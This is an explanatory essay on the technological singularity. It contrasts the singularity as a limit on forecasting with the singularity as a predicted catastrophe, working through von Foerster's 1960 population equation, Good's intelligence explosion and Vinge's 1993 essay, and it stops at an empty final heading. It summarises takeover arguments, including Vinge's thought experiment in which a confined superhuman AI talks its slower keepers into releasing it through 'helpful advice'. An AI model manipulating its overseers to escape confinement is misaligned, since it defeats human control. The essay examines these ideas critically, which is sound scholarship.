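# The technological singularity: a limit on forecasting or a predicted catastrophe?

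## What "singularity" means and how the two readings differ

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence or runaway technological growth transforms the world. Mathematicians were discussing something like it in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularized the name in a 1993 essay, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued about it since.

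People who write about the singularity don't all mean the same thing by it. Some mean a limit on forecasting, a point past which people can no longer use their current concepts and models to predict what will happen. Others mean a disaster, usually human extinction, which they believe they can foresee. The two ideas often appear in the same sentence. In December 2026, Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, described the singularity in Newsweek as a turning point at which AI "transcends human control and comprehension". Losing comprehension would limit forecasting, whereas losing control would affect everyone and might well be predictable. Sanders also noted that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date.

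### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. For example, 1/(1 − t) equals 1 at t = 0, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, but it is undefined at t = 1, where the formula would divide by zero. If t stands for time, the curve goes to infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. An exponential function such as 2^t doubles at every step but stays finite at every date. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) uses these two functions to raise what he calls a quibble, which is that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, so their singularity is not a mathematical one.

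One equation can describe both exponential and hyperbolic growth. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and suppose it grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If φ is greater than 1, the percentage rises as knowledge accumulates. This is hyperbolic growth, and X becomes infinite after a time of 1/[g(φ − 1)X₀^(φ−1)], where X₀ is the starting stock. In 1960, an equation of this kind predicted that the human population would become infinite in November 2026.

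Some economists have ruled out any φ above 1 because infinite knowledge is absurd. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought this too hasty. In his 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, he wrote that a model can fit the present and the near future well, then stop applying before the date when it predicts infinity because something outside the model intervenes. On that view, the infinity is a sign that the system is about to start behaving differently, but it doesn't show what the new behavior will be.

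Physicists have a similar debate about gravity. Under general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, collapsing matter can form a singularity. *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this as "a breakdown in spacetime". The most widely accepted criterion involves a path that ends after a finite time and cannot be extended, so a traveler following it would run out of spacetime. Some physicists accept this as a surprising fact about the universe. Many others conclude that the theory no longer applies there, and that its description breaks down rather than spacetime itself. They can point to Newton's theory, in which the gravitational potential of a point particle also becomes infinite, though nobody believes that infinity is real.

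An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light can escape. Popular accounts of the technological singularity confuse it with the singularity inside the black hole. General relativity still works at the horizon, but people outside cannot see past it. Suppose an astronaut falls toward a black hole and flashes a lamp at every tick of her watch. Observers at a safe distance receive the flashes further and further apart, and she seems to freeze just above the horizon. She notices nothing unusual as she crosses it, and no local measurement could detect the crossing. Once she is inside, every path open to her leads to the singularity. The observers therefore know how her fall ends, even though they will never see it.

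In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) traced the technological metaphor to black holes rather than to pure mathematics. On this account, people cannot foresee events after a singularity, just as they cannot see past a black hole's horizon. The choice of image matters because a better theory could repair one that has broken down, whereas theory might describe what lies behind a horizon but could not make it visible.

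### Von Neumann's remark and Good's explosion

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in a memorial article for the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to how people live. Together these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, in a single sentence of an article mostly about mathematics.

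The context of von Neumann's remark suggests a milder meaning than the doom readers have since found in it. In the sentence just before it, Ulam reported von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future", which is a worry about people losing interest in mathematics. The remark also doesn't mention intelligent machines. In *The coming technological singularity*, a 1993 essay reprinted by The Decoder, Vinge comments that von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect.

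"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, and von Neumann and Ulam both knew it. Near an ordinary singularity, such as the one in 1/(1 − t), a function goes to infinity. In every neighborhood of an essential singularity, however small, a function takes every possible value, with at most one exception, infinitely often, so extrapolating toward such a point is hopeless. It is not known whether von Neumann chose the adjective for that reason. A page later, however, Ulam used the same branch of mathematics to describe von Neumann's political forecasting, calling it "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. By Ulam's account, the forecasts were amazingly good up to the end of the Second World War. The almost immediate calamity that von Neumann considered extremely likely after the war did not happen.

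I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the discussion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

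Good added a condition: the machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage nearly always omit this condition, as Gizmodo has pointed out, and Walsh and Sandberg both end the quotation before it. Without it, Good appears to promise that further invention will need no human effort. The condition makes that promise depend on solving a control problem, and Good left open what happens if nobody solves it.

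Good had been blunter a few years earlier, writing in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Turing had gone further in 1951. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

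Good still favored building the machine, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on constructing one early. But he declined to predict how machines would design later generations, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In the same paper, he admitted that the engineering would become unforeseeable and made a conditional forecast of how things would turn out for people, and he saw no conflict between the two.

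### Three schools and nine meanings

The word "singularity" had come to mean so many things that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had done much to spread it, tried to sort out its uses. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, he described three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that people underestimate future change. They expect about as much change in their lifetimes as the recent past brought, but technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. The school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that can be used to predict when AI will arrive.

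Yudkowsky named the event horizon school after the black hole and credited it to Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past, not just in its gadgets. Its strong claim is that predicting a superhuman intelligence would require being at least as smart as it is, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable".

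The intelligence explosion school descends from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself a member. The school argues that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. When that technology is AI, researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. The strong claim is that this loop runs like a nuclear chain reaction and quickly produces superintelligence, an intelligence that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task.

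The chain-reaction comparison shows what must be true for the strong claim to hold. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of about the same size. If k is below 1, the chain adds up to 1/(1 − k) times the first improvement and then stops. If k is 1 or more, only physical limits cap the total. Yudkowsky claims that k exceeds 1. Walsh, who doubted that a runaway would happen, imagined a system in which each generation gains half as much as the one before. If such a system first improved by 50 percent, it could keep improving forever without quite doubling its intelligence. Good's argument establishes that a better machine could follow, but not how much better it would be, so it does not settle which of them is right.

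Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. One holds that nobody can predict that period at all, and the other holds that progress will by then be far ahead of the old trend. He found it "very annoying" when people mixed the schools together.

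Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, including a shift to a new form of organization, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of an explosion. The ninth, progress that becomes infinite, had few if any defenders. Sandberg found that many writers combined several meanings, and Vinge did so within one essay. The events they describe may well occur together, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest. Eden found a starker ambiguity. Some authors picture a singularity of artificial minds and rank it among the greatest threats to human existence, while others picture people merging with their technology and overcoming disease and aging.

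None of Yudkowsky's three schools includes disaster. The idea of an intelligence explosion concerns only capability. Predicting extinction requires a further premise about what the machines will do with that capability, a question Good addressed with the word "docile."

### The two readings

On the prediction-limit reading, the singularity is the point beyond which people can't use present concepts and models to predict what will happen. This limit depends on forecasters as well as on the world, so it could move if their concepts improve. On the catastrophe reading, the singularity is, or would by default bring, a specific disaster that people can forecast. Stephen Hawking came close to this reading in December 2014, when he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (quoted in Walsh). He said it would redesign itself at an increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow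 biological evolution, could not compete. "Could" is weaker than a forecast, but Hawking names an outcome and a mechanism that people can examine.

The prediction-limit reading has a strong and a weak version. Strong unpredictability means that nothing useful can be known about what follows the singularity. Weak unpredictability means that forecasts become less detailed and less reliable, to a greater degree than long-range forecasts ordinarily do. Yudkowsky attributed the strong version to Vinge, but Vinge's own summary was milder. Vinge (1998) wrote in *Singularity*, a message to an online discussion, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked to speculate about the aftermath, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and that he considered some scenarios more likely than others,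 a ranking that strong unpredictability would rule out.

Whether people can see what is coming and whether it will hurt them are separate questions, so there are four possibilities.

| | No disaster follows | Disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| Present concepts fail | Opaque and harmless: work, science and daily life change past recognition, and people do well in ways nobody could have described beforehand | Opaque and fatal: humanity ends by a route that nobody could have described beforehand |
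| Present concepts still work | Foreseeable and harmless: docile machines take over invention, roughly on the schedule that growth curves suggested | Foreseeable and fatal: machines improve themselves and displace people by a mechanism that someone had already spelled out |

Whether a singularity can consistently be described as both opaque and fatal depends on how strong the unpredictability is. If it is strong, a disaster may still happen, but nobody has grounds to predict it, so a person cannot consistently hold that nothing useful can be known and also forecast extinction. That person has no grounds for reassurance either. If the unpredictability is only weak, both readings can be true together, because the outcome can be predicted even when the events leading to it cannot, as with the astronaut behind the horizon. Much of the later argument about superintelligence is over whether anyone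 has good grounds for such confidence about the outcome.

Different evidence would also count against each reading. If detailed forecasts of what happens after a singularity turned out to be right, that would count against the prediction-limit reading, even if they had forecast something terrible. The catastrophe reading would be weakened if people came through a singularity safely, even if it had astonished everyone. If a predicted date passes without a singularity, that shows only that the date was wrong.

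## The 1960 equation that predicted an infinite population in November 2026

One such date passed on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, had arrived at it 66 years earlier with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their article in *Science*, *Doomsday* (1960), was about population growth rather than thinking machines. It fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of estimates of the world's population, and the curve went to infinity late in 2026, a moment they called "doomsday". Followers of the economist Thomas Malthus had long warned that a growing population would outrun its food. Von Foerster and his students thought technology would keep everyone fed, and that their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death" by crowding.

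### Why more people might mean faster growth

The simplest population model assumes that births per head minus deaths per head stays constant, which gives exponential growth. Biologists usually also account for crowding. As numbers rise, animals compete for food and predators find them more easily, so growth per head falls and the curve flattens into an S shape. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes roughly follow this curve.

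Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that human growth per head rises with the population. Flies cannot cooperate, but people can talk to one another and form coalitions. They reasoned that larger coalitions do better in a game against nature, and that in the limit the whole species acts like a single player. As support, they cited the build-up of societies over historical time, the recent growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. They put the idea forward tentatively and tested it against population records.

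### How a growth law reaches infinity on a definite date

Let N be the number of people and t the time in years. Exponential growth follows the equation dN/dt = rN, where r is a fixed growth rate per person. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting population. This population is finite at every date.

Now suppose that growth per head is proportional to the population, so that a constant c times N replaces r:

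dN/dt = cN²

This is the case φ = 2 of the equation for knowledge given earlier. To solve it, divide both sides by N²:

(1/N²) dN/dt = c

The left side is the rate at which −1/N changes. So 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year:

1/N = 1/N₀ − ct

Turning both sides over gives the population:

N = N₀ / (1 − cN₀t)

Because 1/N falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at a finite time, t = 1/(cN₀), when N becomes infinite.

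The product cN₀ is the growth rate at the start, so the waiting time is one divided by that rate. For a population of 3 billion growing by 1.5 percent a year, about the rate that the fitted formula gives for 1960, the waiting time is one divided by 0.015, or 66.7 years. The first doubling takes half of that time, 33.3 years, the second takes 16.7 years, and the third takes 8.3 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into 66.7 years because each takes half as long as the one before. If the population instead grew exponentially, at a constant 1.5 percent a year, every doubling would take about 46 years, and there would be about 8.2 billion people after 66.7 years.

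### Fitting the curve

"Doomsday" lets growth per head rise as N^(1/k) and finds k from the data, rather than assuming an exponent of exactly 2. This gives the formula N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K sets the scale and t₀ is the date of doomsday. The case just worked through is k = 1.

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958. The authors left out figures that seemed to be copied from one another, so as not to count the same estimate twice. They then used least squares, a standard method that picks the constants giving the smallest total of squared errors, and obtained:

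- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, plus or minus 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The formula is therefore

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

and population growth is proportional to N raised to the power 2.01, very close to the simple case. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent, which is impressive for three constants and two millennia, although the older estimates were themselves rough.

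"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives the population's doubling time as 0.445 of the time left until doomsday. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's general formula gives 0.50, which makes the doubling time in 1960 about 34 years, not 30.

They also argued that the date was becoming steadily easier to predict. With the population figures available in his day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the error had fallen to about ten years, they said, because the forecast reached only 4 percent beyond the last observation.

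That 4 percent is a share of calendar time, which is a poor measure for this curve. According to the formula, the population doubled slightly less than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in the 69 years after that. The growth it predicts becomes biologically impossible before the population becomes infinite. From about May 2025, the formula has the population doubling in less than nine months. Even if nobody died, every woman and girl on Earth would have to bear twins in each nine-month period to match that growth.

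The authors knew that their curve could be pushed too far, at least into the past. For fun, they ran it backward to find the date of a hypothetical "Adam", when N equals 1, and got about 200 billion years ago, though astronomers at the time put the age of the universe at 24 billion years. Their explanation was that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning in the distant past, but they gave no similar warning about the last few years before doomsday.

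### How the forecast fared

The formula can be checked year by year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | about 7.8 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

The forecast did well for more than three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern of Western University in Canada, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the population began to fall behind it around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms puts the change slightly later, writing in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. The difference is trivial, since the two curves were crossing at about that time.

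The formula assumed that the population growth rate would keep rising, but Amanda Shendruk notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that global growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Anyone who compared only population totals would have missed this failure for a generation. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2 percent a year, faster than the formula's 1.7 percent, and by 1974 there were half a billion more people than the formula predicted. The formula's steepening curve took another 20 years to catch up.

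The failure shows up sooner in doubling times, which the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) set out in *News just in* the day before the predicted doomsday. The population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion, in 1805. The next doubling, to 2 billion, took 121 years, and the one to 4 billion took 48. The doubling to 8 billion, completed in 2022, also took 48 years. The formula gives 47 years for the growth from 2 to 4 billion, which is almost exactly right, but only 23 for the growth from 4 to 8 billion. Hart concluded that humanity had slowed down to "merely exponential growth". DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the 2026 population at about 8.3 billion, close to the 8.2 billion that steady growth of 1.5 percent a year would have produced from 3 billion in 1960. The match is partly luck, since the real rate was higher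 at first and lower later.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Hart reports that annual births fell from 32 per thousand people in 1960 to 16 now, and the average number of children per woman from five to 2.2. The News International's *1960 study predicted doomsday next month* (2026) attributes the change to modernization and education, which the 1960 authors had wrongly expected to speed up reproduction. The same article criticizes them for ignoring the planet's carrying capacity, the largest population it can support. This criticism is weaker, because the authors discussed models with such a limit and gave reasons for thinking that people could escape it, and the slowdown did not come from reaching one. Hunger persists, but food supply broadly kept up, as they had said it would.

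The predicted date has a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, giving a range from May 2021 to May 2032, so an uneventful 13 November 2026 could not refute the equation. The population count had already refuted it. Even with doomsday moved to May 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives a population of 33 billion in November 2026, four times the real number.

### What the authors meant by "doomsday"

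Press reports interpreted the equation differently from the beginning. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) presented the event as a plain forecast in its headline. In the same month, Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth causes. The subtitle of von Foerster's own article supports Time's interpretation, because it states that the population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The Science News headline omitted this condition.

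The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The arithmetic does permit the date, because 2026.87 covers a few days in the middle of November. But with an error of 5.5 years, naming any day was absurd, especially a Friday the 13th. The match with his birthday may not have been entirely chance, since adding or dropping one of the 24 estimates would probably have moved the result by more than a few days.

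It is harder to say how far the joke extends. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and MacEachern has compared the paper to a stage illusion, with a setup, an extraordinary turn and a reveal that returns things to normal. Drawing on von Foerster's papers, MacEachern (2026) reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that humanity was originally going to "choke" to death, until von Foerster and his coauthors decided that squeezing was funnier. Von Foerster never stepped out of the role. He defended the article with spirit in an exchange of letters that *Science* printed in March 1961 (*Doomsday*, listed in a library catalog under Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). He even wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter before learning that its author was joking too, and had to revise his reply at the last minute. He never wrote about human population again.

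"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a device that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. The proposal fell within cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, a field in which von Foerster was a leader. By the paper's calculation, such a device in 1960 would have had to cut the birth rate to about half its level, so that the average family had slightly more than two children. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and would get harder with every year of delay.

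Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, thinks this section contains the real message. He was responding to an article by Javier Birchenall in *Science* in autumn 2026, which revisited the model's early successes and eventual failure. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) objects that judging the paper as a forecast overlooks its humor. He says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and that people should act on population growth before finite resources limited it.

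The second half of that account is easy to confirm from the text. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says there is "no need to wait" for an external mechanism, and it teases optimists for hoping that something, somehow, will stop the race. So it urges regulation more than it predicts it. The first half depends more on Rocha's memory of the conversations. The paper never says that extrapolation is hopeless. It says with "considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace for at least three more generations, though that sentence may be deadpan.

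Cohen's main criticism, which he made to Newsweek, was that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but the paper's final section is almost entirely about that choice, and its target was very close to what happened: half the birth rate and 2.2 children per woman.

Von Foerster and his co-authors did not make clear who would decide how many children people had. The measures they listed included legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and one-way space travel. MacEachern asks whether they had birth control or coercion in mind, and finds a partial answer in a letter of November 1960. A housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle age, had read about doomsday in Time. She wrote to von Foerster that the problem would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted,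 and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Her diagnosis has held up better than the peoplo-stat. Some governments did use coercion in the decades that followed, but birth rates also fell across countries that never tried it.

### What an infinite population could tell anyone in 1960

The equation illustrates Sandberg's point that an infinity in a model is a sign of coming change. If the curve accurately described the past, a reader in 1960 could have been sure, without knowing any demography, that growth would leave its old pattern before about 2027. That reader also had good reason to want to influence the change.

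But famine, war, crowding and contraception would each have kept the population finite, and the equation gave no reason to expect one rather than another. It also didn't predict when the trend would break, only that it had to break before November 2026. The growth rate began to fall within a decade of publication, more than half a century before that date, and the cause was contraception, which many families welcomed. The paper's title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", presented the result as a predicted catastrophe, but the mathematics supported only a limit on the model.

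Some of the 2026 commentary grouped the paper with failed prophecies. Improbable Research's *Doomsday* (2026) suggested that the authors might have joined the doomsday predictors who shared the 2011 Ig Nobel Prize in mathematics, a comic award, if their predicted date had been earlier. Shendruk, who compiled about 280 dated predictions of the end, considers such dates poor guides to the future but good records of what people feared at the time. That is a fair description of the paper's title, but the equation should not be grouped with those predictions, because it gave a population for every year and anyone could see when it went wrong.

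Von Foerster's equation also continued to attract interest after population growth stopped following it. SSC Podcast (2019) carried a reading of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that opens with the equation, and other writers have fitted similar curves to world economic output. Demographers can forecast population beyond November 2026 because they count births and deaths by age group instead of extending one curve for the whole species. The estimates Hart cites put the peak at 10.3 billion toward the end of the century.

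## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge also dated his forecast by extending a curve, but his curve was for computer hardware and he gave a range of dates. In March 1993 he told VISION-21, a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. NASA's proceedings list him as a featured speaker, with a talk subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. In the abstract of his essay, he warns that soon after people can create such an intelligence, "the human era will be ended". Vinge defined the singularity as a failure of prediction, but this warning sounds like a predicted catastrophe, and he moved between the two ideas without marking the change.

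### The column in Omni

Vinge had been working on the idea for a decade. In a 2001 interview, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He had realized there that if people ever built a mind equal to their own, they would soon stop being the creative force behind progress, and the results would be "in some sense unknowable". In January 1983 he published a column about the idea in the magazine Omni. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

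The column compared the coming transition to the center of a black hole and predicted that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Vinge wrote that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. In 1983 he treated catastrophe as something that might prevent the singularity and keep the future understandable, but by 1993 he also saw it as a possible result of the singularity.

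### Four routes and a faster kind of progress

The 1993 essay begins with four ways in which technology might produce a superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up". Large networks might do so together with their users. People and computers might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the brain directly. In *Technological Singularity*, a lightly revised text of the talk, Vinge (1993) gave the variety of routes as one reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive.

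Having four routes raises the chance that at least one succeeds by less than it seems to, because Vinge says the first three depend largely on better hardware. For example, if each route had a 30 percent chance of success and all four were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 76 percent. If the first three instead succeeded or failed together, it would be 51 percent.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. It was less certain how much computing power would be needed to match the brain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close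 to Vinge's own range. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap takes about 15 years to close and the larger one about 50.

Vinge then argued that progress would speed up once such minds were driving it. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because each new design has to be tested in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that ran such tests even faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. It could also create still smarter minds in even less time, as Good had argued. Vinge expected developments once thought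 to be a million years away to arrive within the next century.

### Discarded models and the opaque wall

Vinge defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He predicted that the idea would become commonplace as the event approached, but that the event might still come as a great surprise.

Vinge drew his evidence from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology could do, and Vinge reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their most extreme inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led them to something unknowable in the near future. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* likewise reports that many of the genre's top writers had become unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead.

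This is stronger evidence about novels than about the future. A novelist needs far more detail than an insurer or a general does, including characters, motives and a society that readers can follow. Someone could still estimate the chance that people survive a future that is much too strange for a plot.

### Bans, prisons and rules

Vinge then asked whether anyone could prevent the singularity. He acknowledged that it might never happen. If the brain was as powerful as a minority thought, designers might fail to automate the work of improving hardware, and progress would level off in the early 2000s. But he was sure that the singularity would happen if it could, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a country that bans such an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

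Vinge also did not think people could keep a superhuman machine confined. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had suggested confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, and the prisoner could surely use those years to devise "helpful advice" that would also open the door. The argument assumes that the masters would act on the advice, which is plausible because they would have little reason to keep a prisoner whose advice they never used.

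Drexler's other option was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable than unrestricted machines, so competition would favor the dangerous ones.

Vinge thought things could get "pretty bad". He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening. Just as people use animals in many ways, superhuman minds might find uses for minds of about human ability. They might build these minds into larger systems as components, and give them a devotion to the job that would have put a person in a mental hospital in 1993.

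### What Vinge claimed to know

Most of Vinge's forecasts are about the approach to the singularity. He gave a range of dates, predicted that bans would fail, and described several symptoms. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work until "true technological unemployment" arrived, ideas would spread ever faster, and the dilemma of the science-fiction writers would reach other creative fields. He called what comes after the singularity unknowable. For what would happen a month or two later, or a day or two, he had "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He could consistently forecast the approach while declining to forecast what followed.

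Vinge's remarks about the aftermath are harder to reconcile with the definition. The easiest is the end of the human era, since saying that smarter minds drive progress almost means that people have lost their leading role. Extinction doesn't follow in this way, and Vinge supplied no premise about what those minds would want or do. He called extinction possible but gave no probability. Despite its alarming abstract, the essay therefore presents catastrophe only as a possibility.

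Vinge also guessed at what the world would be like after the singularity. He distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-level mind running very fast, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight by running fast for a thousand years. He thought people would get their "best guesses" about the later world by considering the strong kind. Such minds, he suggested, would probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and they might copy and merge parts of themselves. Some guesses can be better than others only if something useful can be known about that world.

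Vinge made the stronger claim in conversation, telling Wired in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to Elon University's database of predictions. The essay fits the weak version of unpredictability much better. By 1998 Vinge was telling critics that his conjectures and scenarios, taken together, were not consistent.

Vinge's value judgments also seem to conflict. Near the end of the essay, he imagined the best outcome he could, in which people become their own successors and live as long as the universe lasts. To live that long, a mind would have to keep growing until it had little in common with the person it started from. He concluded that the new era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". If so, it is not obvious what he meant by calling it pretty bad a few pages earlier. The two judgments may be compatible because they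 concern different outcomes. Everyone's death is a disaster by present standards. But present moral concepts depend on people being separate, so they may not be enough to judge whether it is good for people to merge into larger minds.

### "The most likely non-catastrophic scenario"

Vinge returned to the subject often, and in the 2000s he settled on calling the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon". When he used the phrase in a September 2005 talk to the Accelerating Change conference, he said that the singularity was not certain and that it could itself be catastrophic (Vinge, 2005).

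Taken literally, the two statements conflict. They are consistent if "non-catastrophic" excludes only disasters that occur without a singularity, such as nuclear war. Vinge had in mind the dangers that the astronomer Martin Rees described in *Our Final Hour*. On this reading, he claimed that if civilization avoids those dangers, a singularity is more likely than stagnation. Someone could agree while giving ordinary disasters a 50 percent chance, a singularity 35 percent and stagnation 15 percent, and still expect a good share of singularities to end badly, because the claim compares how likely the outcomes are, not how safe they are.

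In his notes for a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) again called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. The summary by the talk's organizer, the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), omits that qualifier and gives his view as the singularity being the most likely outcome, which is a much stronger claim.

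Vinge also took both sides of the question in the 2007 talk. He told the audience that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to people as "opera is to a flatworm". But he also doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, because he thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since humans can function without massive networks. When the host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge said, "About four hours." That was presumably a joke, but he made the argument about backups seriously and repeated it in 2010. In doing so he predicted what superhuman minds would want, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that people cannot imagine what follows the singularity.

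Vinge thought the main danger was speed. In a soft takeoff, the transition lasts years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one. In 2008, according to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he thought a hard takeoff was more likely, despite being less hopeful about it, and that one experiment would transform the world in hours.

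In July 2010, Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that he stood by the range from 2005 to 2030. He said people had learned nothing more about the world after the singularity, because the most intelligent actors in it would be beyond them. He answered "maybe 'yes'" on whether they had learned more about the run-up, which he had a method for studying by then.

### Scenarios and symptoms

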